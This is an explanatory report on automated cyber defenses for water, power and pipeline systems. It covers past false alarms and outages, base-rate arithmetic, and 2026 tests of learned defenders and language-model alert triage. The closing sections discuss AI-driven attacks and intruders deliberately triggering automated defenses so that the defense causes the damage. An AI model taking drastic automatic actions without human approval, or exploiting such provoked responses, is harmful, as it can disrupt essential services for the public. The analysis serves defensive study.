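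Technicians who check old logs after breakdowns are likely to find something strange now and then. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. Suppose each has one pump failure a year, and one system in 200 has an odd but innocent login in its recent logs. Checking the logs after every failure would then turn up 250 suspicious logins a year, even with no attacks. In Illinois, the login came five months before the failure, which made a connection even less likely.

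Software that blocked foreign logins would have stopped Mimlitz in June. The district had just asked him to log in, so it would have known immediately why he was blocked, and the false positive would have delayed him by a few minutes. Software that shut off the pumps whenever someone logged in from Russia would have stopped the water supply in response to the same login.

ICS-CERT had not found the cause of the pump failure when it published its bulletin. Weiss objected that control systems keep too few logs to rule out an attack, and told SC Magazine that there was "no evidence that a cyberattack didn't occur either" (*Illinois water pump failure not a cyberattack*). Weiss was right about the logs, but the case for an attack depended mainly on the Russian login, and once Mimlitz had explained it, this pump failure was no more suspicious than any other.

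### A laptop in Vermont, 2016

On 29 December 2016, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security published technical traces of a Russian hacking campaign that they called Grizzly Steppe. Officials also shared malware code and internet addresses with executives from 16 sectors, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *The Utility Cyber Attack that Wasn't, for Now*. The next day Burlington Electric, the city-owned utility in Burlington, Vermont, found a match on one laptop.

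Accounts differ on how Burlington Electric came to flag the laptop. Snopes' *Vermont Power Grid Infiltrated by Russian Hackers* describes a scan of the utility's systems. The South China Morning Post's *Malware found on US energy company laptop may not be result of Russian hack* says an employee's computer connected to a suspicious address while he was checking his Yahoo email. Seven Days' *Burlington Electric Discovers Russia-Linked Malware on Laptop* (2016) reports that the utility isolated the laptop, told federal officials, and said that same night that the laptop was not connected to the grid systems.

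The Washington Post reported, citing US officials, that Russian hackers had penetrated the electricity grid through a Vermont utility. It withdrew the claim a day later in an editor's note, and on 2 January 2017 a second story questioned whether a laptop at the utility was linked to Russia at all, according to Seven Days' *Morning Read* (2017). Investigators had found Neutrino on the laptop, a common kit that criminals spread through online advertising. Fortune (2017) could not establish whether the officials had passed on wrong information or the reporters had made false assumptions.

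Contact with an address that attackers have used is weak evidence of an attack, because other people use many of the same addresses. Officials told the Post that computers elsewhere in the country had also contacted the address in the Burlington case. Suppose one office computer in 1,000 contacts a listed address on an ordinary day. A utility with 200 computers would then have a false match about every five days, and 1,000 such utilities that received the list at the same time would have about 200 false matches on the first day.

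The staff isolated the laptop, which left one employee without a computer for a few days. Software could safely have done the same without asking anyone. Automatically blocking every listed address at every utility would have been riskier, because a mistake in the list would have affected all of them at once. The real damage came from announcing an attack on the grid. A call to the utility would have prevented that, because its staff knew the laptop was not connected to the grid.

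### The lye setting at Oldsmar, 2021

Oldsmar, a small city near Tampa, Florida, adds a little sodium hydroxide, or lye, to its drinking water to control acidity and remove metals. At about 8 a.m. on 5 February 2021, an employee at the treatment plant reportedly saw someone log in remotely but was not concerned, because colleagues often did so. At 1:30 p.m. the setting for lye went from 100 parts per million to 11,100, and the employee immediately changed it back.

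Officials told Connecticut Public (2021) that the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers. The higher lye level would also have set off acidity alarms, according to ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021).

Three days after the event at the Oldsmar plant, Sheriff Bob Gualtieri announced that it had been a cyberattack. Al Braithwaite, then the city manager, attended the news conference. He later said that detectives had learned that five of the plant's computers had remote access for a consultant, and assumed that someone had used it to attack the plant. Federal agencies then pointed to the remote-access system, poor password security and outdated Windows software. Many small utilities have these weaknesses even when nobody is attacking them, so finding them at Oldsmar was weak evidence of an attack.

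In March 2023 Braithwaite called the event a "non-event" at a conference. According to Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023), Braithwaite said that the FBI had reached this conclusion after four months. Its prevailing theory, he said, was that the employee who reported the change had accidentally caused it by "banging on his keyboard". The FBI itself said only that it could not confirm a targeted intrusion, and the sheriff's office said in April 2023 that its case was still open.

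The Water Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which circulates security warnings among water utilities, had raised the possibility of human error early on. According to CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*, it suggested that someone might have meant to change 100 to 110 or 111 and failed to delete the trailing zeros. Replacing the first digit of 100 with 111 gives 11,100, which matches the reported setting. But this does not explain why the employee reported watching someone else make the change, and the public evidence is not enough to determine whether he was mistaken.

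A limit on the setting would have protected the water in either case. If the plant never needs more than a few hundred parts per million, the control system can reject any setting above 500, whether an intruder or an employee enters it. The software does not have to detect an attack, so the base rate of attacks hardly matters. Cutting off remote access automatically would not have prevented a typing mistake at the plant. Shutting the plant down would have threatened the supply of 15,000 customers over a setting that one person had already corrected.

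For two years, officials cited Oldsmar to argue for more spending and stricter rules. The head of CISA mentioned it at a budget hearing, and an Environmental Protection Agency official referred to it when announcing new security requirements for water systems. Braithwaite said that other city managers thanked him for months because their requests for security money now succeeded. People who benefit from an alarm have little reason to check whether it was true. The weaknesses deserved attention with or without an attack, as Jennifer Lyn Walker of the water information center told CyberScoop.

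### The Colonial Pipeline shutdown, May 2021

None of these three alarms interrupted anyone's water or power. Three months after Oldsmar, a real attack led the Colonial Pipeline Company to shut down its whole pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Investigators found no sign that the attackers had reached the pipeline's controls.

Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, a Colonial Pipeline employee found a ransom note on a computer in the office network. The criminal group DarkSide had encrypted the company's files. The employee told the control-center supervisor, who ordered the pipeline shut down. Staff began at about 5:55 and had finished by 6:10, according to *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021), the chief executive's written statement to the Senate. Every employee has the authority to stop work for safety reasons.

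The staff had strong evidence of an attack on the office network and none that it had reached the controls. Blount told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, in *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), that the staff probably did not know for days whether the attackers could get in and change the pressure or flow. By the time of the hearing, a month after the attack, Mandiant, the security company that investigated, had not confirmed any evidence of the attackers in the control network. Blount added that DarkSide does not typically attack such systems. At first the company could not rule out a physical attack either, and its employees drove more than 29,000 miles inspecting the line.

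Colonial ran some local lines by hand within hours, but it did not begin returning the main system to service until the evening of 12 May, five and a half days after the stop. At the usual rate of about 100 million gallons a day, the stoppage interrupted about 550 million gallons of deliveries. The system had been completely down only once before, for a couple of hours at the turn of the millennium.

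Drivers hurried to fill their tanks, and some filled garbage bags with gasoline. This panic buying emptied many stations faster than the lost deliveries alone would have. At the peak, more than 15,000 stations were out of fuel, including 90% of those in Washington, D.C. On 17 May, several days after the pipeline restarted, 11,667 stations still had no fuel, according to Claims Journal's *US Gas Stations Still Shut, Prices at 7-Year High on Slow Recovery* (2021). The average US price reached $3.03 a gallon, passing $3 for the first time since October 2014, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Average US retail gasoline price exceeds $3/gal for first time* (2021).

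### Was the shutdown right?

Blount defended the shutdown as the surest way to contain an attack whose origin and extent were unknown. Experts interviewed two years later for Axios' *Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack's unexpected legacy* (2023) also defended it. Malware that encrypts the control computers can leave operators unable to see the pressure in thousands of miles of pipe, and an intruder who controlled the pumps and valves could do more harm.

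The first argument against Colonial's decision to shut down its pipeline is that a pipeline with well-separated networks could have cut the links between them and kept running. E&E News' *Colonial touts cyber 'best practices.' It was still hacked* noted that the company had not explained why an attack on its office systems was so dangerous to its controls.

Several reports gave another motive for the shutdown. CNN and the newsletter Zero Day, both cited by Utility Dive, reported that Colonial's billing system was down and the company could not work out what its customers owed. Jonathon Monken, a grid-security specialist, told E&E News that a pipeline operating without this data could not be sure of being paid. Colonial said financial risk played no part in the decision. The supervisor ordered the shutdown so soon after the ransom note that concern about the malware seems the more likely reason,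 but billing could still have influenced how long the shutdown lasted.

Invented figures show why the length of the stop matters. Suppose attackers who took over the controls would do $10 billion of damage, and stopping the pipeline would prevent it. If five and a half days without fuel cost the public $1 billion, the stop is worthwhile only if the chance of a takeover exceeds 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. If fuel stored along the route limits the cost of a six-hour stop to $20 million, a 0.2% chance is enough. A supervisor who knows only that criminals are in the office network can easily justify the first six hours. For each further day, the supervisor needs better evidence or a way to run the pipeline without the suspect computers.

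In 2022 the federal pipeline regulator proposed fining Colonial nearly $1 million, saying that the company had not planned adequately for a manual restart and that this had contributed to the effects of the shutdown. A rule that stopped the pipeline automatically when a ransom note appeared would have saved an hour at most, whereas Mandiant traced the intrusion back to 29 April, eight days before the note. Human judgment did not prevent a needless stop either, because the people in the control room had no more information about the controls than the software would have had.

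### The McAfee update, 21 April 2010

Security software on ordinary computers acts without approval every day, usually by quarantining a file (moving it to where it cannot run). On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent its customers a routine update of the patterns its software uses to recognize malware. One new pattern matched svchost.exe, a core file that Windows uses to run many of its services. On computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, the software identified the file as a virus called Wecorl and removed it. The computers lost their network connections, and many restarted repeatedly.

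McAfee estimated that the error affected less than 0.5% of its business customers, but some of those lost thousands of machines. About 8,000 of 25,000 computers at the University of Michigan's health system and medical school crashed. Hospitals in Rhode Island postponed some operations and turned away emergency patients without serious injuries, and police in Kentucky shut down the computers in their patrol cars. The Australian supermarket chain Coles closed 18 stores because their tills stopped working.

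McAfee withdrew the update within hours and issued a corrected one, but the damaged computers had no network connection and could not download it. Technicians had to visit each computer, start it in a restricted mode, and restore the file from quarantine or copy it from an unaffected machine.

The pattern's false positive rate per file may have been very low, and few people would have noticed if it had misjudged a file from a rarely used program. But svchost.exe was on every Windows XP computer, so every machine with the affected versions of Windows and the antivirus software could fail at once, a common-cause failure like that of the solar inverters in California.

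A person reviewing the first few alarms would have had good reason to doubt them, because a real virus rarely infects the same system file on thousands of computers within minutes of an antivirus update. McAfee could also have caught the mistake by running the update on one computer of the affected type. It said afterwards that its tests had not covered that combination of Windows and its own product.

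### The CrowdStrike failure, 19 July 2024

Fourteen years later another security update disabled far more computers, although the software had not mistaken anything harmless for a threat. Falcon, a monitoring program from the security company CrowdStrike, runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly sends it small files that specify which behavior to look for. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, one of these files made Falcon try to read a 21st value from a list of 20, which crashed Windows.

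The tests had missed the mismatch because earlier files accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program never had to look it up. A fault in a separate checking tool let the new file through. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows devices.

Airlines canceled thousands of flights, including about 7,000 at Delta over five days. Hospitals postponed procedures, and emergency call lines failed in several US states. Many computers crashed on every restart before they could download the corrected file, so staff had to delete the faulty one by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a long recovery key for each machine. CrowdStrike said 97% of its Windows installations were working again six days after the failure.

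A false positive rate could not have predicted this failure, because the detector never classified anything. Asking someone to approve the file would not have helped either, because it had passed its checks and nothing in it looked dangerous to a reader. Running it on a few real computers for ten minutes would have revealed the problem. Many customers had chosen to delay new versions of Falcon, but the delay applied only to the program, not to the detection files.

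### Staged releases and protected files

CrowdStrike now sends detection files to a small group of computers first, watches for crashes, and widens the release in steps. Customers can choose to receive the files later. Microsoft now requires gradual releases from security companies in its Windows partner program. It has also developed a way to repair computers that cannot start, and has begun working with those companies on running security software outside the kernel.

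Releasing updates in stages delays protection against new attacks, but it limits the damage from a bad update. Suppose a company protects ten million computers, and one update in 10,000 crashes every computer that receives it. If the company sends each update to every computer at once, an update crashes 1,000 computers on average. If it first sends each update to 10,000 computers and stops if they crash, the average falls to one.

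Suppose the remaining computers wait six hours, and a new attack that the update would block hits one unprotected computer in a million every hour. The delay then leads to about 60 infections, far fewer than the 1,000 crashes. The two numbers are equal when the attack hits about one computer in 60,000 an hour. A faster outbreak could justify skipping the stages, despite the risk of crashing every computer.

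After the 2010 failure, McAfee said it would add tests for updates that affect critical system files, and a list of known good files that the software should not remove. The list identifies each file by a hash, a number calculated from the file's contents, which is harder for an attacker to imitate than a filename. Makers of industrial control systems often advise plants to test updates on a spare computer, and to set antivirus software on control computers to report suspicious files without removing them.

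That advice leaves malware in place until somebody reads the alarm. On an office laptop, the delay is usually worse than losing access to a file for an hour, but a control-room computer may be the operators' only view of a running process.

### Too few attacks for a reliable base rate

The number of attacks on operational technology (OT) depends on what counts as an attack. By 2024, the industrial security company Dragos had identified nine families of malware built to attack industrial control systems. Waterfall Security, which sells equipment for protecting such systems, counts publicly reported cyberattacks that physically disrupted industrial or infrastructure sites. Dragos also counts ransomware attacks on industrial companies, most of which begin in the office network.

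| What counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Malware families built to attack control systems | 9 between 2010 and 2024 |
| Cyberattacks with physical disruption | 76 in 2024, affecting 1,015 sites |
| Ransomware attacks on industrial organizations | 1,693 in 2024 |

The annual figure in the last row is more than 2,000 times the figure in the first. Colonial belongs in the second and third rows but not the first, because the company itself stopped the pipeline and investigators found no malware in its controls. A detector in a control network is meant to detect intruders in that network, so the ransomware count would greatly overstate how often there is one to detect.

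A base rate also needs a denominator, and nobody has a full count of the world's industrial sites. Even with a good denominator, a rate based on one or two attacks is very uncertain. Suppose a country has 50,000 water systems, and investigators confirm one case of chemical tampering in ten years. The best estimate is one case per 500,000 system-years, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 20 million to one in 90,000. If the one case was Oldsmar, and an employee had in fact mistyped the number, the count and the lower end of the interval both fall to zero.

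The break-even rule sets very different limits at the two ends of the interval. Suppose a detector catches 90% of such attacks, and stopping one saves 1,000 times the cost of a needless shutdown. The rule then allows about one false shutdown in 100 years at the high end, but only one in about 22,000 years at the low end. No plant could run a test long enough to show that its detector meets the second limit.

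More years of data would narrow the interval only if the rate stayed the same. Lightning strikes lines at roughly the same rate from one decade to the next, but attackers respond to politics, money and each other's successes. The records also contain errors in both directions. The Petro Rabigh refinery mistook the first shutdown caused by the Triton malware for a mechanical fault, and Weiss's complaint about missing logs applies to many older plants.

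In 2022 Congress directed CISA to write rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. These reports would give a fuller count of the attacks that operators recognize, but would not include attacks mistaken for ordinary breakdowns. The deadline is also short compared with the 13 days it took to clear the contractor in the Illinois case, even though his name was in the log.

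## Automated defenders tested on replica networks

Attacks on operational technology are too rare to show whether an automatic defense would work, and researchers cannot attack a running plant to test one. Instead, they build a replica of a network, attack it many times with software, and train a program to decide when to intervene. In 2026, two teams at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm published such experiments, one using a replica of a small water plant and the other a replica of an office network.

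### How a learned defender decides

The defending program can observe the intruder only through indirect signs, such as log alerts or the amount of traffic between machines, which ordinary work also produces. From these signs it calculates a belief, which is a probability for each stage the intruder may have reached on each machine. Each action the program can take and each stage of the attack has a numerical penalty. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible belief, and training searches for the policy with the lowest total penalty. Mathematicians call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process.

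Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained an automated defender on a replica of a plant with two water tanks. Each tank has a controller, and three supervisory computers send commands to the controllers. The intruder starts in the office network, finds and breaks into a supervisory computer, studies how it runs the tanks, and then tampers with the tanks.

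Every 30 seconds the program receives six packet counts. One covers all traffic between the parts of the network, three cover traffic between each supervisory computer and the offices, and two cover traffic to and from each tank's controller. The program can then do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank, or reset everything. A reset reboots the equipment, changes its network address and renews its passwords, which can briefly interrupt the plant.

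| What the program pays for | Cost |
|---|---|
| A computer the intruder has scanned | 0.2 per period |
| A computer the intruder has broken into | 1.5 per period |
| A computer the intruder has studied and can use against the tanks | 3.5 per period |
| A tank the intruder has tampered with | 10 per period |
| Resetting one computer | 2 |
| Resetting one tank | 3 |
| Resetting everything | 12 |

Suppose the program puts the chance that the intruder has tampered with a tank at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The next packet count is four times as likely after tampering as without it. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise to 4 to 19, or 17%. The expected penalty for leaving the tank alone for another period is then 0.17 × 10 = 1.7, less than the penalty for a reset. A second such count raises the odds to 16 to 19, or 46%, and the expected penalty to 4.6, which is more than the penalty for a reset.

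The simplest defender in the study resets a tank when the probability of tampering reaches a threshold, using thresholds that depend on the penalty for a reset. If the threshold equals that penalty, the defender resets the tank as soon as tampering is 30% likely, and seven in ten resets made at that probability would be unnecessary.

A learned policy can improve on the comparison because it also counts later penalties. A computer the intruder has just broken into adds a penalty of only 1.5 per period, less than the penalty for a reset. But the intruder is then two steps from the tanks, so an early reset may lead to a lower total penalty over the whole attack. Reinforcement learning finds such policies by running many simulated attacks and favoring the choices that led to lower totals.

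### Rebooting water tanks on six packet counts

To make the simulation realistic, Le and Stadler attacked the replica for 14 days and recorded the traffic over 40,000 periods. Measuring how traffic depends on the full state of the plant would have taken about 100 million periods, or some 95 years. They therefore measured only how traffic depends on the intruder's latest action, which leaves out any effect of the program's own resets.

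The best program keeps 500 guesses about the state of the plant and revises them every period. Le and Stadler tested it on the replica against one attacker that takes the shortest path to the tanks, one that explores first, and one that avoids equipment the program has just reset. In 20 episodes of 50 minutes against each, it performed almost as well as a program with full information about the intruder's actions. In simulation it also beat the threshold rule. Programs that worked directly from recent packet counts, without such guesses, performed worse and less consistently, and a version that used the last four counts tended to do worse than one that used only the latest.

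Le and Stadler do not report how many of the resets were unnecessary. They also did not compare the program with human operators or with doing nothing, so the experiment does not show that the plant was better off with the program.

Each period, the program uses a model of the attacker's behavior to move its 500 guesses forward, then checks them against the traffic. Pogorelec (2026) pointed out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the best program therefore works from a description of the adversary it is defending against. A real plant would not have that description. An intruder who paused for a week between steps might make the guesses badly wrong. Le and Stadler did not test other kinds of attack or other plants.

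They also left operational safety for later work. In their model, the penalty for resetting a tank is 3 whether the tank is half empty or about to overflow. Refineries and reactors are at extra risk when they restart, so a constant penalty is probably wrong for the situations that matter most. Pogorelec suggests avoiding this problem by using the belief to show operators, on a console, the probability that an intruder has taken over each machine. The operators would then decide which machines to reset.

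### Thirty-seven machines and five people

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) compared their programs with people and with doing nothing. They used the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range, a facility for staging attacks on virtual computers. The network's 37 machines handled equipment maintenance, orders for spare parts, and salaries. In most of the comparisons below, simulated employees exchanged emails, opened files and used remote desktops while an automated attacker tried to take over machines. Each episode lasted two hours, about as long as the attacker needed to reach its goals when nobody stopped it.

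The attacker had two versions. The guided one kept to the fastest path to the payroll server, while the exploratory one chose machines more randomly and could use more techniques.

A defender could shut a machine down or block its traffic with other parts of the network. The party responsible for designing the network's functions had rated each machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and these ratings set the costs. For every 30-second step, an office computer cost 7 points while the attacker controlled it, 5 while it was off and 2.5 while it was isolated. Shutting one down was therefore worthwhile only if the attacker would otherwise have taken it with a probability above 5/7, or 71%. For isolation the figure was 36%. (A machine that the attacker can use to reach others justifies action at lower probabilities.)

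The alerts were not nearly precise enough for that. Nyberg and colleagues ran the network without an attacker and counted how often the alerts still pointed to an attack step, such as an attempt to guess a password. On average, each attack step falsely appeared in 1.7% of time steps, and in 3.3% when the simulated employees were at work. At the 3.3% rate, each attack step would falsely appear about eight times in a two-hour episode of 240 time steps.

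They tested four automatic defenders:

- A rule-based program acted against any machine with an alert.
- One learned program had trained in a simulator with perfect alerts.
- Another learned program had trained with 1% false alerts and 1% missed ones.
- The last defender did nothing.

Five people with experience in log analysis did the same job, using a monitoring dashboard and a web form that offered the same two actions. Three faced the guided attacker and two faced the exploratory one.

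The results come from 134 episodes, about 30 for each type of automatic defender. The table gives the mean costs in points with the simulated employees present.

| Defender | Exploratory: harm from attack | Exploratory: harm from defense | Exploratory: total | Guided: harm from attack | Guided: harm from defense | Guided: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 |
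| Learned, trained with false alerts | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 |
| Doing nothing | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 |
| Rule-based | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 |
| Learned, trained without false alerts | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 |

Against the exploratory attacker, people reacted more slowly than the most aggressive program but did not let through measurably more damage, and they caused less than a tenth as much disruption. Against the guided attacker, they let through about 700 points more damage than that program but caused about 11,000 points less disruption.

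### Why doing nothing won

The guided attacker captured few valuable machines, so it did only 2,883 points of damage when left alone, and no defense could prevent more than that. The better of the two learned programs prevented 1,228 points of damage and caused 4,157 points of disruption. If the program had behaved the same way against a more harmful attack, the attack would have had to be about 3.4 times as harmful for the damage prevented to match the disruption. The exploratory attacker did far more damage when left alone. Against it, the same program prevented 7,843 points of damage and caused 5,565 points of disruption, so it would have been worth using even if the attack had been a quarter less harmful.

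On average, the three people who faced the guided attacker prevented 742 points of damage and caused 815 points of disruption, so they did about as well as if they had done nothing. One of them did better, with a total of 2,372.

Most of the disruption came from false alerts. Without simulated employees, the better of the learned programs totaled 3,214 points against the guided attacker, not much worse than doing nothing. Adding the employees roughly doubled the false alert rate and raised that program's disruption from 1,541 points to 4,157. Disruption slightly more than doubled for the other two programs. Damage from the attack also rose for these two, perhaps because the attacker had more time while the programs dealt with false alerts.

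Training with false alerts made the learned program wait more often, in 94% of its decisions compared with 85% for the one trained on perfect alerts. But it trained with a false alert rate of 1%, and the measured rate with employees at work was more than three times as high. Training at that rate might have made it wait even more often.

The experiment's limits affect the comparison with people most. Two or three people per attacker are too few for a reliable average. They also knew they had to defend the network for two hours, which is easier than watching a quiet network for years. Against the exploratory attacker, the better of the learned programs had a mean total of 8,597 points with a standard deviation of 4,745, because in some episodes it let the attacker into the office computers. The ranking also depends on the designers' ratings. An organization that cared less about availability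 would have found the programs more useful.

Nyberg and colleagues did not measure how often the alerts missed a real attack step, and because of a mistake one kind of step never appeared at all. The machine where the attacker started was mistakenly left without monitoring software, so no defender could see or remove the intruder there. An early version of the isolation command also cut the isolated machine off from the monitoring server, so the defender could not see what happened on it.

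The do-nothing comparison also helped the researchers discover a fault that had disabled the attacker for several rounds. They had credited the defenders with stopping the attacker until they saw that doing nothing scored just as well.

### An attack in every episode

Both KTH teams tested their defenders with an attack under way in every episode. On a real network, nearly every two-hour period is free of attacks, and the harm from false alerts adds up across all these periods.

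The better of the two learned programs saved 2,278 points per exploratory attack compared with doing nothing. If only one of the 4,380 two-hour periods in a year contains such an attack, the program comes out ahead only if it loses less than about half a point, on average, in each of the others. Isolating one office computer for a 30-second step loses 2.5 points, so the program would break even if it did this about once every ten hours.

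A real intruder would not leave after two hours, so stopping one could save much more. If the program saved a thousand times as much, its allowance would rise to about 520 points per quiet period, which is less than the 600 points of disruption from isolating one office computer for the full two hours. Nyberg and colleagues did not report how much disruption the program causes without an attacker, but against the guided attacker it caused about 4,200 points in two hours.

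### Language models that read the alerts

Automatic responses would do less harm if there were fewer false alarms, and one way to reduce them is to have language models investigate each alert. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, discussed earlier, models removed most false alarms but also hid real attacks. Other work from late 2026 shows how much the error rate depends on the design of the investigation and on the test.

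Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, on 1,247 alerts from a simulated company network, 225 of them from an attack. For each alert, the model could search the network's logs before closing the alert or passing it to an analyst. Of the five common methods the team tried, the best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%. Newer models may do better.

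Many of the errors followed searches that found nothing. When the model searched step by step, it closed 98.6% of attack alerts for which no search returned a record, and 30.3% of those for which at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the model searched in the wrong place. One method that asked the model to review its own decisions corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

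Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among several copies of the model. One investigates and proposes a verdict, another challenges the verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a third decides. Closing an alert requires stronger evidence than passing it to analysts. This design missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and passed on 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones (1.2%), so analysts received 18.4% of all alerts. Each alert took about 13 seconds to process and cost about 11 cents.

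When this system passes on an alert, the odds that the alert is real rise about 83-fold. At the security center where 0.01% of alerts were real attacks, about one in 120 alerts passed on would be real. The system does much better than any reviewer discussed so far, but that rate is still far too low for automatic shutdowns.

The test was easier than these figures suggest. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about web-server errors, and neither rule produced any of the harmless alerts in the sample. A fixed filter that forwarded only alerts from those two rules would have caught more of the attack alerts than the new design, with no false alarms. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well the system separates attacks from harmless activity that resembles them. In a second simulated attack with more varied techniques, the system caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and forwarded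 two harmless ones.

In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) used real alerts from a large company. Their software, developed at Baidu and East China Normal University, writes instructions for a language model from 100 past alerts of one type and the analysts' decisions on them. It accepts instructions only if the model misses no threat among those 100 when following them. If no instructions pass, people continue to handle the alerts. The team then tested the instructions on 150 later alerts of each type. The share of harmless alerts closed can be calculated from the accuracy they report.

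| Type of alert | Threats among 150 alerts | Threats caught | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 | 100% | 34% |
| Suspicious program on a computer | 60 | 81% | 76% |
| Stolen login credentials | 19 | 100% | 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 100% | 98% |

For suspicious programs, the model missed about one threat in five, although it had missed none in the earlier sample. Without special instructions, the same model did worse, missing 23%. The perfect results are less certain than they look. Catching all five threats in the last row is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true miss rate as high as 45%, and the limit for the 19 credential alerts is about 15%. The model was graded against the analysts' own decisions, so a threat they overlooked would count as harmless.

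*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* also tested a fixed policy to limit the damage from wrong verdicts. The policy sends the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and lets the model close others only when it reports high confidence. In three simulated periods, 102 of the 127 attacks that the detector found reached analysts regardless of the model's verdicts, and those verdicts kept none of the other 25 from analysts. In three new periods, they kept 4 of 23 from analysts. The detector was the bigger weakness, finding 88% of attacks of the types its rules were tuned for and 17% of other attacks.

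### Do attacks move too fast for approval?

Many people in the security industry argue that defenders can no longer wait for a person to act. In *AI expert warns ‘machine-speed’ cyberthreats may require faster defenses than human-led responses* (Sinkewicz, 2026), AI security specialist Yagub Rahimov says that human-led defenses may struggle to match coordinated AI attacks, though he sees no need to panic. Richard Werner writes in TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch* that an August 2026 intrusion into a major AI infrastructure platform ran from start to finish without a human attacker. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, wants defensive AI to find and remove threats as fast as such attacks happen. Ferguson (2026), in *Assume Autonomy*, also expects defensive systems to act alone, but urges security leaders to rethink authority, oversight and recovery first.

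Some of the people who make this argument sell defenses against such attacks. Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks* warns that AI can now find and exploit weaknesses at machine speed, then explains how to build a defense from Microsoft's products. The warning may still be right, but Microsoft's commercial interest is a reason to look for measurements.

In *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks*, the academic engineer Ghanem (2026) argues in more detail that language models help attackers study a plant's public documents, write convincing maintenance emails and combine small weaknesses into a path to the controls. Plants change their defenses slowly, often only at scheduled reviews. Ghanem says reconnaissance that once took weeks now takes an afternoon, but offers no measurements to support this.

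In *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, disputes the idea that only AI can stop fast attacks. He blames vendors' marketing for this idea and points out that worms have spread without human help for decades. He argues that the defenses that work against even the fastest attacks are not new and need no AI. His argument strongly supports preventive measures, such as closing unnecessary remote access, but gives less support to requiring human approval, because a worm that spreads by itself can also move faster than a person can respond.

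The strongest evidence for keeping people in charge is the cyber-range experiment, in which people did far better than the programs. But the attacker in that experiment needed about two hours to reach its goals, which gave people time to check the alerts. The programs might do better against an attacker that needed only five minutes.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* measured the effect of waiting for human review in its simulated company. Automatic containment on the model's verdict stopped 17 attacks, at a median of 8.9 minutes. Human review of every alert stopped 32, at a median of 28.7 minutes, but people had to review 76 alerts a day instead of 6. Automation's advantage of about 20 minutes is decisive only against an attacker who does most of the damage in the first half hour.

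Two of the 16 automatic actions a day hit harmless activity. If the other 14 all hit attacks, the precision was 88%. But the simulated company had 200 employees and faced about 49 attacks a day, far more than any real company of that size faces. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and harmless activity stayed the same, the system would take about 0.14 correct actions and two wrong ones a day, and its precision would be about 7%. That might be acceptable for locking a laptop for ten minutes, but not for rebooting a water tank's controls.

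Ghanem is concerned about speed, but his design still requires an operator's approval for drastic steps, such as restricting commands to the controllers. When weak signs of an intrusion appear, his program proposes more detailed logging, an extra login check for outside vendors, or decoy files that no employee has reason to open. None of these affects the physical process, so a false alarm does little harm. A separate safety check compares every proposal with the plant's rules before it takes effect.

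In 1,000 simulated attacks on a factory with 74 networked devices, 24.7% reached the physical process when the defenses never changed, 7.1% when fixed thresholds triggered the changes, and 3.3% with Ghanem's program, which also raised fewer false alarms than the fixed thresholds. These figures depend on a simulated attacker, and the design has not been tested in a real plant, but they suggest that a program can react early without the power to stop anything.

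Tsegai and colleagues likewise describe their language-model system as support for analysts, and recommend human review of decisions with serious consequences.

### Alarms that an attacker provokes

A false alarm rate measured on ordinary activity covers only accidental false alarms. An intruder who knows the defense is automatic may be able to set off alarms on purpose, so that the defense does the damage. Nyberg and colleagues warn that automated defenders may give attackers new openings. Ghanem adds that a control that always triggers at the same threshold gives useful information to anyone who probes it.

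Something similar happened by accident in the cyber range. The exploratory attacker scanned office computers that it could not always capture, and the scans alone raised alerts. The defenders could do little about the alerts except block the computers' connections, which lost them points. They would lose 9,600 points by isolating all 16 office computers for two hours and 19,200 by shutting them down. They lost 10,875 by leaving the exploratory attacker alone. So an attacker who provoked a full shutdown would do more harm than one who broke in and met no resistance.

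The danger is greater in a plant, because an automated defense may be able to do things an intruder cannot. In the water-tank replica, the intruder needs several steps to reach a single tank, but the defending program can reset both tanks and all the supervisory computers at once. At the Petro Rabigh refinery, intruders set off a protective system and stopped part of the plant, probably by accident.

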